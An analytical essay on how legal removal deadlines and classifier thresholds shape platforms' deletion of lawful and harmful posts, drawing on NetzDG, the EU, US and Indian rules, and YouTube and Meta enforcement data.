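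More staff would solve much of this, and Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a platform could afford them. In their simulation, the moderators Twitter reported having prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, while the maximum British fine is 10%. But a firm compares the cost of staff with the fine it expects to pay, which may be a small fraction of the maximum. Removing posts unread also costs less than hiring people to read them, and it meets a deadline equally well.

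### The default for unread items

When the hour is up, 18,000 items remain unread, and each must either stay up or come down. If 2% of them are harmful, roughly the share in the review band above, leaving them all up produces 360 misses, while taking them all down produces 17,640 false alarms.

With p = 1 and h = 100, a strictly liable platform would lose about 36,000 by leaving the posts up and about 18,000 by removing them, so it removes them. If a post is worth 10 to society, removing the posts costs society about 176,000, compared with about 32,000 for leaving them up.

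The default therefore works as a second threshold. A firm could truthfully say that its software removes only posts with a risk above 80%, while removing, an hour later, every post in the review queue that its staff hadn't reached. Someone studying the 80% threshold would see no change on the day of the surge, even though the risk at which posts were removed had fallen to the bottom of the review band.

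The firm could choose an intermediate default, such as removing only the unread items above a 1% risk, or hiding an item or showing it to fewer people until a reviewer gets to it. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) recommend removing only obvious cases at once and reducing the visibility of doubtful items while the platform assesses them. This limits the damage from both errors, though it would not satisfy a law that demands removal.

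### Who starts the clock?

A deadline's effect on the threshold also depends on the event that starts it.

When a platform receives an official order about an item, a court or an authority has already decided that the item is illegal. If that decision is wrong, the court or authority made the mistake. The platform only has to confirm that the order is genuine and find the item, so it needs no risk score. Grimmelmann and Zhang find that liability doesn't distort a platform's decisions about items it actually knows are harmful. A short deadline has little effect on the threshold here, unless the platform must also look for copies and near-copies.

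A good user complaint makes a post easier to check because it identifies the post and explains what is wrong with it. But people can complain without investigating. In Grimmelmann and Zhang's model, if users complain about everything, their complaints no longer help the platform tell harmful posts from harmless ones but still make it liable for all the harmful ones, as it would be under strict liability. A deadline makes this worse because outsiders control how many posts the platform must check, and an organized group can create a surge by reporting its opponents' posts all at once.

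When a deadline starts with the firm's own detection, the firm controls how many deadlines it faces, because each flag from its classifier starts one. It could respond by immediately removing whatever it flags. It could also send fewer items to review, since an item it never flagged has no deadline. CompuServe and Prodigy faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when looking for harmful material could increase a company's liability. Such a deadline can therefore raise the threshold for review while lowering the threshold for removal.

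Deadlines that start with an order or a complaint also don't cover the time before anyone notices the post, which is often most of the delay. Truong and colleagues examined platforms' own records of illegal content removed in 2024 and estimated that the average delay from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube, where most of the cases concerned copyright. Yet most platforms report a median response time of less than 24 hours after being notified. If those reports are right, a stricter deadline for answering complaints would remove only a small part of the delay.

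### The case for speed

The simple model leaves out the harm a post does while it waits for a reviewer. If 10% of the harm happens before a reviewer reaches the post, and p, h and c stay the same, the upper end of the review band drops from 80% to about 7%. Above that level, even without a legal deadline, it is better for the platform to remove a post at once than to leave it up until someone can check it.

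If the platform hides posts while they wait to be checked, and this reduces a harmless post's value by 10%, the band runs from 0.3% to 78% and checking keeps nearly all of its benefit.

The harm a delay causes depends on how quickly content spreads. Schneider and Rizoiu measure this by a post's half-life, the time it takes to receive half of its direct reactions. They cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and almost 9 days for YouTube. A 24-hour deadline therefore comes after most of the reactions to a post on Twitter but before most of them on YouTube.

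In one model of how harmful posts spread, each post directly prompts n more on average, so the whole chain has 1/(1 − n) posts. If the platform removes every post after a fixed time, each one prompts a smaller number, m, and the chain shrinks to 1/(1 − m). With n = 0.8, the chain has five posts. Removing each post after it has prompted 90% of the posts it otherwise would cuts m to 0.72 and the chain to 3.6 posts, a reduction of 29%. With n = 0.4, removal at the same point shortens the chain by only 6%. Late removal therefore helps more against content that spreads well, because each post it prevents would have prompted more of them.

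Schneider and Rizoiu fitted this model to about 758,000 tweets from the second half of 2022. Removal after 24 hours reduced harmful posts by 29% for the hashtag #climatescam and by 13% for hashtags about putting America first. Typical half-lives were only 7 and 14 minutes, but their formula implies that 14% and 19% of direct reactions come after the first day. It also implies that removal after one hour would reduce harmful posts by about 47% and 23%.

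Truong and colleagues find a larger effect. They simulated about 10,000 accounts that post and reshare messages on a network like Twitter's. When illegal posts stayed up for less than nine hours on average, removal reduced their spread by 95% or more. When the average was one day, removal reduced the number of people who saw them by about 60%. When it was 46 days, removal had almost no effect on how much illegal content was in circulation.

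In Truong and colleagues' simulation, a removed post disappears from every feed it has reached, but in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, each new post that it prompted stays up for its own 24 hours. Truong and colleagues' one-day delay is an average, so many posts come down much sooner. In both models, harmful posts spread like other posts. Schneider and Rizoiu's hashtags mark contested opinions, which are mostly legal. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "expeditiously" and sets no fixed number of hours, as Truong and colleagues explain, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the limit.

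The models therefore support removing harmful posts within hours, particularly on fast platforms, but they don't account for the lawful posts that a platform removes by mistake when it rushes. Those posts have short half-lives too, so if a platform hides a harmless tweet for a day while it waits for a reviewer, or restores it a week later after an appeal, most of the people who would have read it never will.

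### Reviewers in a hurry

A firm can also meet a deadline by making each check shorter. At 100 items an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. The team of 20 would have to cut that to about 14 seconds to get through the surge within its one-hour limit. Some moderators already work almost that fast. The University of Queensland (2025) reported on interviews with moderators in India who routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each.

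The effect of such haste on accuracy is uncertain because most experiments test members of the public on other tasks. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans to judge whether news headlines were true. Accuracy was 72.7% with no time limit and 69.6% with a six-second limit. The limit made people worse at recognizing both true and false headlines, but it did not noticeably bias them toward either answer. In signal detection theory, this means that time pressure worsened the operating curve and left the threshold roughly unchanged.

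The time limit was mild, since people in a pilot study took a median of 6.9 seconds without one. Participants also earned the same bonus for every correct answer, so the experiment did not test the effect of unequal penalties. A moderator whose employer punishes misses more than false alarms might remove a post when in doubt.

A short deadline can lower accuracy on one kind of case more than on another. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. When they had only two seconds, their accuracy on pairs of different people fell to 58%, little better than guessing, while their accuracy on matching pairs hardly changed. The evidence for this asymmetry is weak because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

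If moderators lost about as much accuracy as the headline readers did, hurried checks would still be much better than none. In the million-item example, three more wrong decisions in every 100 checks would add about 12,500 false alarms and 280 misses, while dropping the checks would add 157,000 false alarms and 1,230 misses.

Better tools might save some time. In one of the few experiments with professional moderators, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024, *Explainability and Hate Speech*) found that structured explanations of why a post might be hateful cut decision time by 7.4%, while generic explanations made no difference. That would shorten a 36-second check to about 33 seconds, which is far from enough to handle a surge.

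Under heavier pressure, moderators may stop weighing misses against false alarms. Those in the University of Queensland study often chose whichever decision was quickest. A tight quota will produce misses if approving a post takes one click and removing it means filling in a form, or false alarms if removal is quicker.

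## Did removal deadlines lead platforms to delete lawful content?

Removal deadlines probably led platforms to delete lawful content, but nobody knows how much. Researchers have studied Germany's law most closely, and the platforms' reports under it include the number of posts deleted but not how many were deleted by mistake. The table compares Germany's law with four others.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Maximum penalty | Wrongful removal |
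|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, NetzDG (in full effect from 2018) | 24 hours if obviously illegal, otherwise usually 7 days | A complaint | €50 million, for systematic failures | No penalty |
| EU terrorist content regulation (applies since 2022) | 1 hour | An authority's order | 4% of global turnover, for persistent failures | Host and user can challenge the order in court |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (enforced since May 2026) | 48 hours | A request from the person shown | $53,088 per violation | Protected if in good faith |
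| India's IT rules, as amended in February 2026 | 3 hours, previously 36 | A court or government order | Loss of safe harbour | Voluntary removal doesn't cost a platform its safe harbour |
| UK Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023 | "Swiftly" | Learning of illegal content | £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is higher | Platforms must consider free expression and handle complaints |

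None of these laws fines a platform for deleting a single lawful post by mistake. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) also shields a platform from claims if it removes a lawful image in good faith and the circumstances made the image look unlawful.

The European and Indian deadlines usually start with an official order, which leaves the platform little to judge. Haste is more likely to cause mistakes under the German and American deadlines, which start with a complaint that the platform must assess itself.

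### Why France's highest court rejected two deadlines

In May 2020 the French parliament passed a law against online hate, known as the Avia law. It would have given platforms one hour to remove terrorist or child abuse material after the administration asked them to, and 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts, such as incitement to hatred, after any user reported them. Each failure could have brought a fine of €250,000 and, under the one-hour rule, a year in prison.

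The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, struck down both deadlines in June 2020. It objected to the one-hour rule because the administration alone decided what was illegal. A platform could appeal, but this did not suspend the order, and no judge could rule within the hour.

Under the 24-hour rule, the platform itself had to judge every reported post, regardless of the number of reports or the difficulty of the legal questions. A single failure to comply was an offence, and the law offered no clear defence for honest mistakes. The Council concluded that platforms would have an incentive to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was manifestly illegal.

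The Council was predicting the effect of incentives and had no removal figures to test its prediction. It did accept a one-hour deadline in 2022, in a French law applying the EU's rule. Under that law, a host or user can ask a court to annul a removal order, and the court must decide within 72 hours.

### Germany's first six months

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied to social networks with at least two million users in the country. The government had some evidence that platforms were leaving up a lot of illegal content. In early 2017 jugendschutz.net, a youth-protection body, tested how platforms handled about 200 reported posts each. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) reports that YouTube removed 90%, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Opponents disputed the test's empirical basis, but the justice minister, Heiko Maas, used the results to justify the law.

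Critics expected the law to lead platforms to delete lawful content. Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018) point out in *NetzDG-Berichte* that a platform risked a large fine for removing too little but faced no legal consequences for removing too much. They collected the platforms' first figures, for January to June 2018. The staff numbers below come from Heldt's *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019).

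| Platform | Items reported | Items removed | Share removed | Staff for these complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% | about 65 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% | about 100 |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% | over 50 |

Gollatz and colleagues give YouTube's total as 241,827, apparently with two digits swapped. Heldt gives 214,827, and the 58,297 removals are 27.1% of that total.

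Echikson and Knodt, writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, saw no sign of a "take down, ask later" approach in these figures. Together the three platforms rejected about 82% of user reports. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for the removal of extremist material, supported the study and employed one of its authors, although CEPS describes the research as independent.

Removal rates may have been low because the platforms had enough staff to check complaints. Twitter's 50 people each had roughly 42 complaints a day, assuming about 125 working days. YouTube had 17 per person per day, and Facebook's specialists had about one item each per week. By comparison, moderators at large platforms handle an estimated 600 to 800 items a day. The specialists' workload was probably even lighter than these figures, because the platforms first checked complaints against their own rules. These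 averages could hide surges, but they do not suggest that the teams had to delete posts without reading them.

Platforms also had less to fear than the €50 million maximum fine suggests. The authorities could fine them only for systematic failures, not for an honest mistake about one post. Platforms had seven days to decide difficult cases, or longer if they needed more facts or referred the case to a self-regulatory body. The Federal Office of Justice's €2 million fine against Facebook in 2019 was for incomplete reporting of complaints.

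Still, the platforms rarely used the extra days. About 98% of Twitter's removals and 93% of YouTube's came within 24 hours. The reports don't show whether most of those posts were obviously illegal or whether reviewers removed doubtful ones quickly to be safe.

### A removal rate is not an error rate

A platform that removes only a tenth of the posts users report may still be wrong about most of those removals, depending on how many of the reported posts were illegal.

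Suppose that, of all reported posts, a share b is illegal and the platform removes a share R. Wrongful removals then make up at least R − b of reported posts (or zero if b is larger than R) and at most the smaller of R and 1 − b.

Twitter removed 28,645 of 264,818 reported posts (10.8%), but we can't tell from that rate alone whether it removed lawful posts. If only 5% of the reported posts were illegal (about 13,200), at least 15,400 of the removed posts would have been lawful. If 20% were illegal, all the removals could have been correct, but Twitter would have left up at least 24,300 illegal posts.

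The removal rate also depends on who reports the posts. Echikson and Knodt describe an EU monitoring exercise in which two expert organizations reported just over 200 posts to the large platforms in Germany, and the platforms removed all of them. Some people read this as evidence of careless deletion, but it could equally mean that the experts reported only clear cases. Ordinary users may report posts because they disagree with them, so a platform that judged all reports by the same standard would reject many more of theirs.

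A rise in the removal rate after a new deadline would be hard to interpret, because the platform might have lowered its threshold or users might have learned what the law covers and sent better complaints. To find the error rate, an independent reviewer has to read samples of both the removed posts and the posts that stayed up. Germany did not require platforms to allow such a review. According to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, the government acknowledged in its 2020 evaluation that it lacked the data to judge the quality of platforms' decisions.

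### How house rules hide legal pressure

Heldt also objects that the reports leave out most of the removals that matter. All three platforms first checked a reported post against their own rules and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. A reviewer checked the post against German criminal law only if it passed the first check and the user had complained specifically under NetzDG. A post that broke German law but not the platform's rules could then be blocked for users in Germany only.

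Facebook also made the NetzDG complaint form hard to find. The button beside a post offered only Facebook's own categories, such as hate speech or harassment. The form was behind a link next to the company's legal information and carried a warning that a false statement could be punishable. Facebook received 886 complaints through the form in six months, covering the 1,704 items in the table. Heldt thinks this design probably broke the law's requirement for an "easily recognisable" procedure, and that it makes the platforms' figures impossible to compare.

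Suppose a platform responds to the threat of fines by widening its house rules to cover everything a German court might find illegal, plus a safety margin. It then deletes more lawful posts than before. Few posts reach the legal check, so the platform reports fewer removals under NetzDG. An auditor who compares the deletions with the house rules finds no mistakes, although the law caused all the additional deletions.

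Gollatz et al. and Heldt raise this possibility but do not establish that it happened. In a German study, *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* (2021), Marc Liesching and colleagues found that platforms hardly applied the statute and made most removals under their own rules. They interpreted this as a sign that the threat of fines was causing over-removal.

NetzDG could plausibly have led platforms to widen their rules, but the evidence would look the same if they had done so for other reasons. Advertisers dislike hate speech in every country, and a platform with one set of global rules saves the cost of training reviewers in each country's criminal law. The case for blaming NetzDG would be stronger if platforms had changed their rules soon after the law changed, in the areas it covers, and more than companies it did not affect.

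### What were the deleted comments?

The free-speech organization The Future of Free Speech examined deleted comments themselves, rather than platforms' counts, from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024) reports that 99.7% of the deleted German comments on Facebook and 98.9% of those on YouTube were legal. More than 56% of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, such as support for a controversial candidate.

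Mchangama, who directs the organization, suggests that fines made platforms overly cautious. But the study could not determine who had deleted a comment: the platform, the page owner or the commenter. A newspaper that deletes abuse from its own Facebook page is not responding to a deadline in NetzDG. Mchangama notes that Meta, Facebook's owner, found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. This figure shows that Meta looks for violations itself, but it doesn't measure how many comments page owners deleted.

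Legal comments made up at least 87.5% of deleted comments on both platforms in all three countries, although NetzDG applied only in Germany. Most deletions of legal comments therefore probably have other causes, such as house rules against insults and page owners' preferences. NetzDG could at most explain why the German figures were somewhat higher.

Even that difference has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a page deletes 970 legal comments and 30 illegal ones, so 97% of the deleted comments are legal. A new law then deters people from writing 90% of the illegal comments. If the page keeps the same standards, it now deletes 970 legal comments and 3 illegal ones, which raises the legal share to 99.7%. The drop in illegal comments makes the page's deletions less precise, just as a low base rate lowers a classifier's precision.

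The finding weakens the common defence that such laws lead platforms to delete mainly what a court would punish. Whether the deletions were wrong depends on whether one expects a private platform to allow everything the law allows, though few users would want to read one that did.

### Less hate online and fewer attacks

The best evidence that NetzDG changed anything comes from outside the platforms' reports. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) collected tweets containing the word "refugee" and scored their toxicity with Google's Perspective classifier. The score is roughly the share of people who would find a post offensive or disrespectful. They compared users who had posted toxic tweets before the law with users who had not.

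After the law took effect, toxicity among the quarter of users who had been most toxic fell by 19% relative to the other users. It fell by about 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD. An earlier study by Andres and Slivko, which compared AfD followers with right-wing users in Austria, found a similar decline.

These results are hard to reconcile with Echikson and Knodt's judgment that the law did not significantly change the platforms' behaviour. They could both be right if much of the change came from removals under the platforms' own rules or from what users chose to write, which the reports don't show. Jiménez Durán and colleagues could see only tweets that had survived, so they could not separate Twitter's deletions from users' restraint.

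They also found that offline anti-refugee incidents fell more in municipalities where the AfD had more Facebook followers per person, by an additional 1% for each standard deviation. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which suggests that the law made it harder to organize attacks online. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. In a separate comparison with 21 other countries, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than expected.

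The 1% estimate assumes that, without the law, incidents would have followed similar trends in all municipalities. The trends were similar before the law, which supports the assumption. The international comparison is probably weaker, because countries record hate crimes differently.

If the estimate of 250 hate crimes prevented is right, it is a strong argument for tolerating some false alarms. At the rate in the first reports, the three platforms removed about 175,000 items a year under NetzDG. If half of them were lawful, the platforms removed about 350 lawful posts for each hate crime prevented. Many people would accept that tradeoff. But this calculation leaves out lawful posts that the platforms deleted under their own broader rules, which may be far more numerous.

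The study can't show whether the platforms deleted too much, because a toxicity score does not measure illegality. If Twitter deleted a rude but lawful tweet, average toxicity fell and the law appeared to work. Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would have to include possible damage to free speech.

The researchers did look for some signs that platforms were deleting lawful content. Use of the affected platforms rose by 8.1% compared with other platforms and other countries, perhaps because less hostile sites attracted more people. *Moderating Without Censuring*, by Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, also reports no significant drop in political discussion or in the range of topics on Twitter. Yet in other research they found that removing toxic posts can distort online debate about as much as removing whole topics. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for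 Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead, which would reduce toxicity with less distortion, but rewriting users' political opinions would raise other objections.

### False complaints about lawful texts

Researchers can measure over-removal more directly by filing complaints about plainly lawful text. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous 19th-century political essay, long out of copyright. It then sent each provider a false copyright complaint, and seven of the ten took the essay down.

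Daphne Keller, who once handled removals at Google, included this test in a list of over-removal studies for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Another study on the list, from Oxford, used a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed the passage without question, while an American one first asked for the formal statements that US copyright law requires, including one under penalty of perjury.

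The Dutch and British providers had no fixed deadline. They risked liability if they ignored a valid complaint and very little if they obeyed a false one, which was apparently enough to make them remove lawful content. Over-removal can therefore happen without a deadline, though a deadline may make it worse.

In 2011, Rishabh Dara sent flawed complaints to seven companies in India, where the rules gave them 36 hours to act on a complaint. Six removed more than the law required, in some cases including material that the complaint had not mentioned. The test had no comparison group with more time to respond, so it can't show how much the deadline contributed.

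Tests with false complaints show how firms handle bad complaints, but real complaints are often better founded. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied requests to remove Israeli pages from Google's search results under American copyright law. Two thirds had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive requester. Of the real copyright requests, at least 88% concerned clear infringements and only 5% concerned uses that were probably lawful. In a 2006 review of requests that Google had granted, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter found serious questions about the validity of 31%.

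The number of successful appeals understates the number of errors, because many people never appeal. In a survey by Jon Penney, only 34% said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken. A French government survey found that 58% of users whose uploads had been blocked challenged the latest decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. These figures imply that about 700,000 people in France had an upload wrongly blocked, not counting those who had a good case but didn't challenge the block.

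Keller points out that most of these studies concern copyright, and that many of the researchers are particularly interested in protecting free expression. She would like to see similar studies by people harmed by illegal content, who might find that platforms ignore many valid complaints. The jugendschutz.net figures from before NetzDG suggest that such studies would find at least some.

### The EU's one-hour rule

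The EU's regulation has produced surprisingly few removal orders. National authorities issued just over 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, or about 85 a month across the EU, according to a European Commission evaluation reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). As of April 2025, content was removed after 92% of orders.

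Over the same period, the authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals, about 56 for each order. A referral is a request for a platform to check an item and remove it voluntarily. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) shows the same preference for referrals in Germany, where orders fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025 because platforms had already removed more content after referrals.

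A referral has no one-hour deadline, but the authority that sends it can then issue an order that does. A platform may therefore remove a doubtful item under its own rules when the referral arrives, which makes the removal look voluntary. Counts of legal orders would then understate the law's influence, as in Germany.

The European Commission defended the EU's one-hour rule in a 2024 report, writing that orders had brought fast removal and that, as far as it knew, nobody had contested any of them. Speed matters because extremists repost videos faster than platforms delete them. In a 2018 study of ISIS videos on YouTube, which Echikson and Knodt cite, 91% had been uploaded more than once and 24% stayed up for more than two hours. The rest were gone within two hours, although the EU did not yet have a one-hour rule.

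The lack of challenges is weak evidence that the orders were right, because people may not want to draw attention in court to a post that an authority has labelled terrorist propaganda. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. Among other measures, the agency proposed external oversight when authorities issue removal orders.

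Removal orders don't require a classifier, but the regulation can still affect classifier thresholds. VUB's *Regulating online terrorist content* explains that authorities can require a host to take measures against terrorist content if they consider it exposed to such content, for example because it has received two or more final removal orders within a year. The host may choose its measures and does not have to automate them, but a firm with millions of uploads has few alternatives to hash matching and classifiers. Two orders could therefore lead a host to lower the threshold for all its users' uploads, and the published totals for orders would not include the lawful posts it then removed.

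### The American 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including realistic images made with AI. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

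So far the FTC has published more about how to complain than about how platforms behave. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited complaints about missed deadlines in September. The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools make sexual images out of ordinary photographs, because the companies appeared to have no removal process. Since the letters are about that apparent lack of a process, they don't show whether firms that obey the law delete too much.

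The law gives platforms a reason to delete lawful content. If one ignored request in 1,000 led to the maximum penalty of $53,088, each ignored request would cost a platform about $53 on average. If wrongly removing an image costs the platform 10 cents, ignoring a request costs about 530 times as much, so the platform would lower its expected costs by removing any image when the chance that the request is valid exceeds 0.2%. It would have little reason to check the request first, because a check would cost more than the 10 cents it might save, based on wage figures from Tonneau and colleagues.

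People could use false removal requests to silence somebody. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) warns that the law doesn't make people liable for fraudulent requests or give the person who posted an image a procedure for objecting. By contrast, American copyright law has a counter-notice procedure, and the perjury statement it requires made the American provider in the Oxford test more careful. If a platform searches for copies, one false request can also lead it to remove many posts.

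The Regulatory Review suggests that Congress may have left out the objection procedure deliberately, to spare victims a second ordeal. Victims also need quick removal, because strangers can copy the image during a long dispute. When the FTC (2026) began enforcement, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the law would give the public, especially children, recourse against "digital exploitation and extortion".

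A very low threshold may be right here. Suppose leaving up a real victim's image does $5,000 of harm, and wrongly removing a picture somebody posted for fun does $10. The break-even probability is again about 0.2%, so the platform's incentive matches the harm. But wrongly removing a picture of public importance, such as evidence of a politician's misconduct, might do as much harm as leaving up a victim's image. The right threshold would then be 50%, though the law gives platforms the same incentive as before.

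Much therefore depends on the share of false requests. That share could be estimated from a random sample of requests and decisions, but not from a count of removals, for the same reason that the German reports were not enough.

### India's three hours

India's new rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government order from 36 hours to three. For a complaint by someone shown in an intimate image, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that fails to comply can lose its safe harbour and become liable for what its users post.

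The government presented the changes as a response to deepfakes and other AI-generated media, which can reach millions of people within hours. A tweet's half-life is about 24 minutes, which gives this reasoning some support, because under the old limit an order would often have taken effect after nearly everyone who would see the post had already seen it.

In India, who can trigger a removal deadline matters more than how long the deadline is. Under the rules that Dara tested, anyone could trigger one by complaining. In 2015 the Supreme Court limited platforms' duty to remove content to cases where a court or the government orders it, which removed much of the incentive to obey false complaints from strangers. Complaints about intimate images still trigger a deadline, and platforms now have only two hours to determine whether the complainant is a victim or an impostor.

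For other content, errors are more likely to come from the order itself. Officials can issue one without a judge's approval, though in late 2025 the government restricted this power to senior officers. X, formerly Twitter, has fought the system in court, arguing that it allows arbitrary censorship. A platform's lawyers could at least read and question an order when they had 36 hours, but in three hours they can do little more than confirm that it is genuine. If the official is wrong, the lawful post still comes down. The French Constitutional Council raised the same objection to the Avia law's one-hour rule.

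Even a perfect classifier would not prevent this kind of over-removal, because the platform removes the post whatever score the classifier gives it. Outsiders would also have trouble measuring it, because many of the orders go through Sahyog, a government portal that the public can't search. Researchers therefore can't draw a random sample of those orders and check how many of the posts were lawful.

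## What do platforms' own figures show when thresholds change?

YouTube lowered its threshold for removing videos in 2020, and Meta raised the thresholds on Facebook and Instagram in 2025. Neither company was responding to a new removal law. False alarms appear to have risen at YouTube and fallen at Meta. It is less clear how misses changed, because a platform can recheck the posts it removed much more easily than it can find the harmful ones it left up.

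### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos, and people then check many of them. In spring 2020 the pandemic sent many of those reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's two options. It could flag only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check, which would leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove videos without human review, which would take down more harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option, and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

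The first-quarter total below comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the extremism and appeals figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
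| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Share of removals reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The success rate of appeals doubled, so a larger share of the removals were probably mistakes. Users appealed nearly the same share of removals in both quarters (2.7% and 2.9%), so a change in who appealed is less likely to explain the difference. YouTube also stopped giving channels a strike, its formal penalty, for most videos it removed without human review. This made a false alarm less harmful to the user but gave them less reason to appeal.

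The jump in total removals is weaker evidence. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) puts the total for the same quarter of 2019 at almost 9 million, so the 2020 figure was only 27% higher. Removals already varied by millions from quarter to quarter before the pandemic. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, YouTube also stopped counting appeals against actions other than removals, such as age restrictions, in June 2020. If the first-quarter figure still included those appeals, the real rise in appeals was larger than the published one.

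YouTube presumably missed fewer harmful videos than it would have under the first option, but it gave no estimate of how many stayed up. The increase in removals doesn't show that it missed fewer, because users may also have uploaded more harmful videos.

As reviewers returned, YouTube assigned them where it thought they would matter most. Two years later, removals had fallen to 4.4 million a quarter, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022). The drop is consistent with a return to more checking, though changes in uploads or rules could also explain it. Across the industry, much of the automation outlasted the emergency. Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had argued that such automation should be temporary. In the group's update six years later, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York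 and McSherry (2026) accept that it is permanent.

### Why appeals undercount false alarms

YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos on appeal, so it had wrongly removed at least about that many. The true number could be far higher, because the owners of 97% of all removed videos did not appeal. YouTube also says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by software in a normal quarter, and with fewer reviewers it would have removed many such videos. If half of all the removals were mistakes, as half of the appealed ones were, the total would be 5.7 million. This is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

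In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) treat the number of successful appeals as a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, not an estimate of it. All three work at Meta, and their argument is theoretical. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform broke its promise, regardless of how many people appealed.

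A few reversals happen for reasons other than error. The user may have supplied new evidence, or the platform may have changed its rules or restored the post as a favour. In this example, the platform kept its promise only if more than 36% of the reversals were of this kind.

Successful appeals undercount false alarms for several reasons:

- Many users never appeal, even when they believe the removal was a mistake.
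- Some users can't appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that the company does not offer appeals where there are "extreme safety concerns".
- The second reviewer works from the same rulebook as the first and may repeat the mistake.

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100,000 of a million posts, and 34% of the affected users appeal, the share who said they would in Jon Penney's survey. If 80% of those appeals succeed, the platform reverses about 27,000 removals. The appeals record then shows an error rate of 2.7%, although the real rate is 10%. The platform could lower the recorded rate further by rejecting more appeals.

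The alternative is sampled re-review, in which experts recheck a random sample of removals. This finds mistakes that nobody appealed, but it costs more, and less widely used languages or rare harms may get too few samples for a reliable figure. The experts also work from the platform's rules and training, so if the platform has misread its own policy, they may make the same error as the classifier and the appeal reviewers.

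Estimating how many violating posts a platform missed requires a sample of the posts that stayed up, but user reports can set a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes a million items but leaves up 140,000 others until users report them. Even if every removal is correct, its recall is at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or about 88%.

### Meta demands more confidence

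On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post. They would also scan only for illegal content and the most serious violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg (2025) described this in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* as a tradeoff in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

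Political pressure pushed the threshold up. Zuckerberg described the recent elections as a "cultural tipping point" in favour of free speech. He also promised to work with President Trump against foreign governments that, in his view, were pressing American companies to censor. False alarms had become more damaging to Meta relative to misses, at least in the United States.

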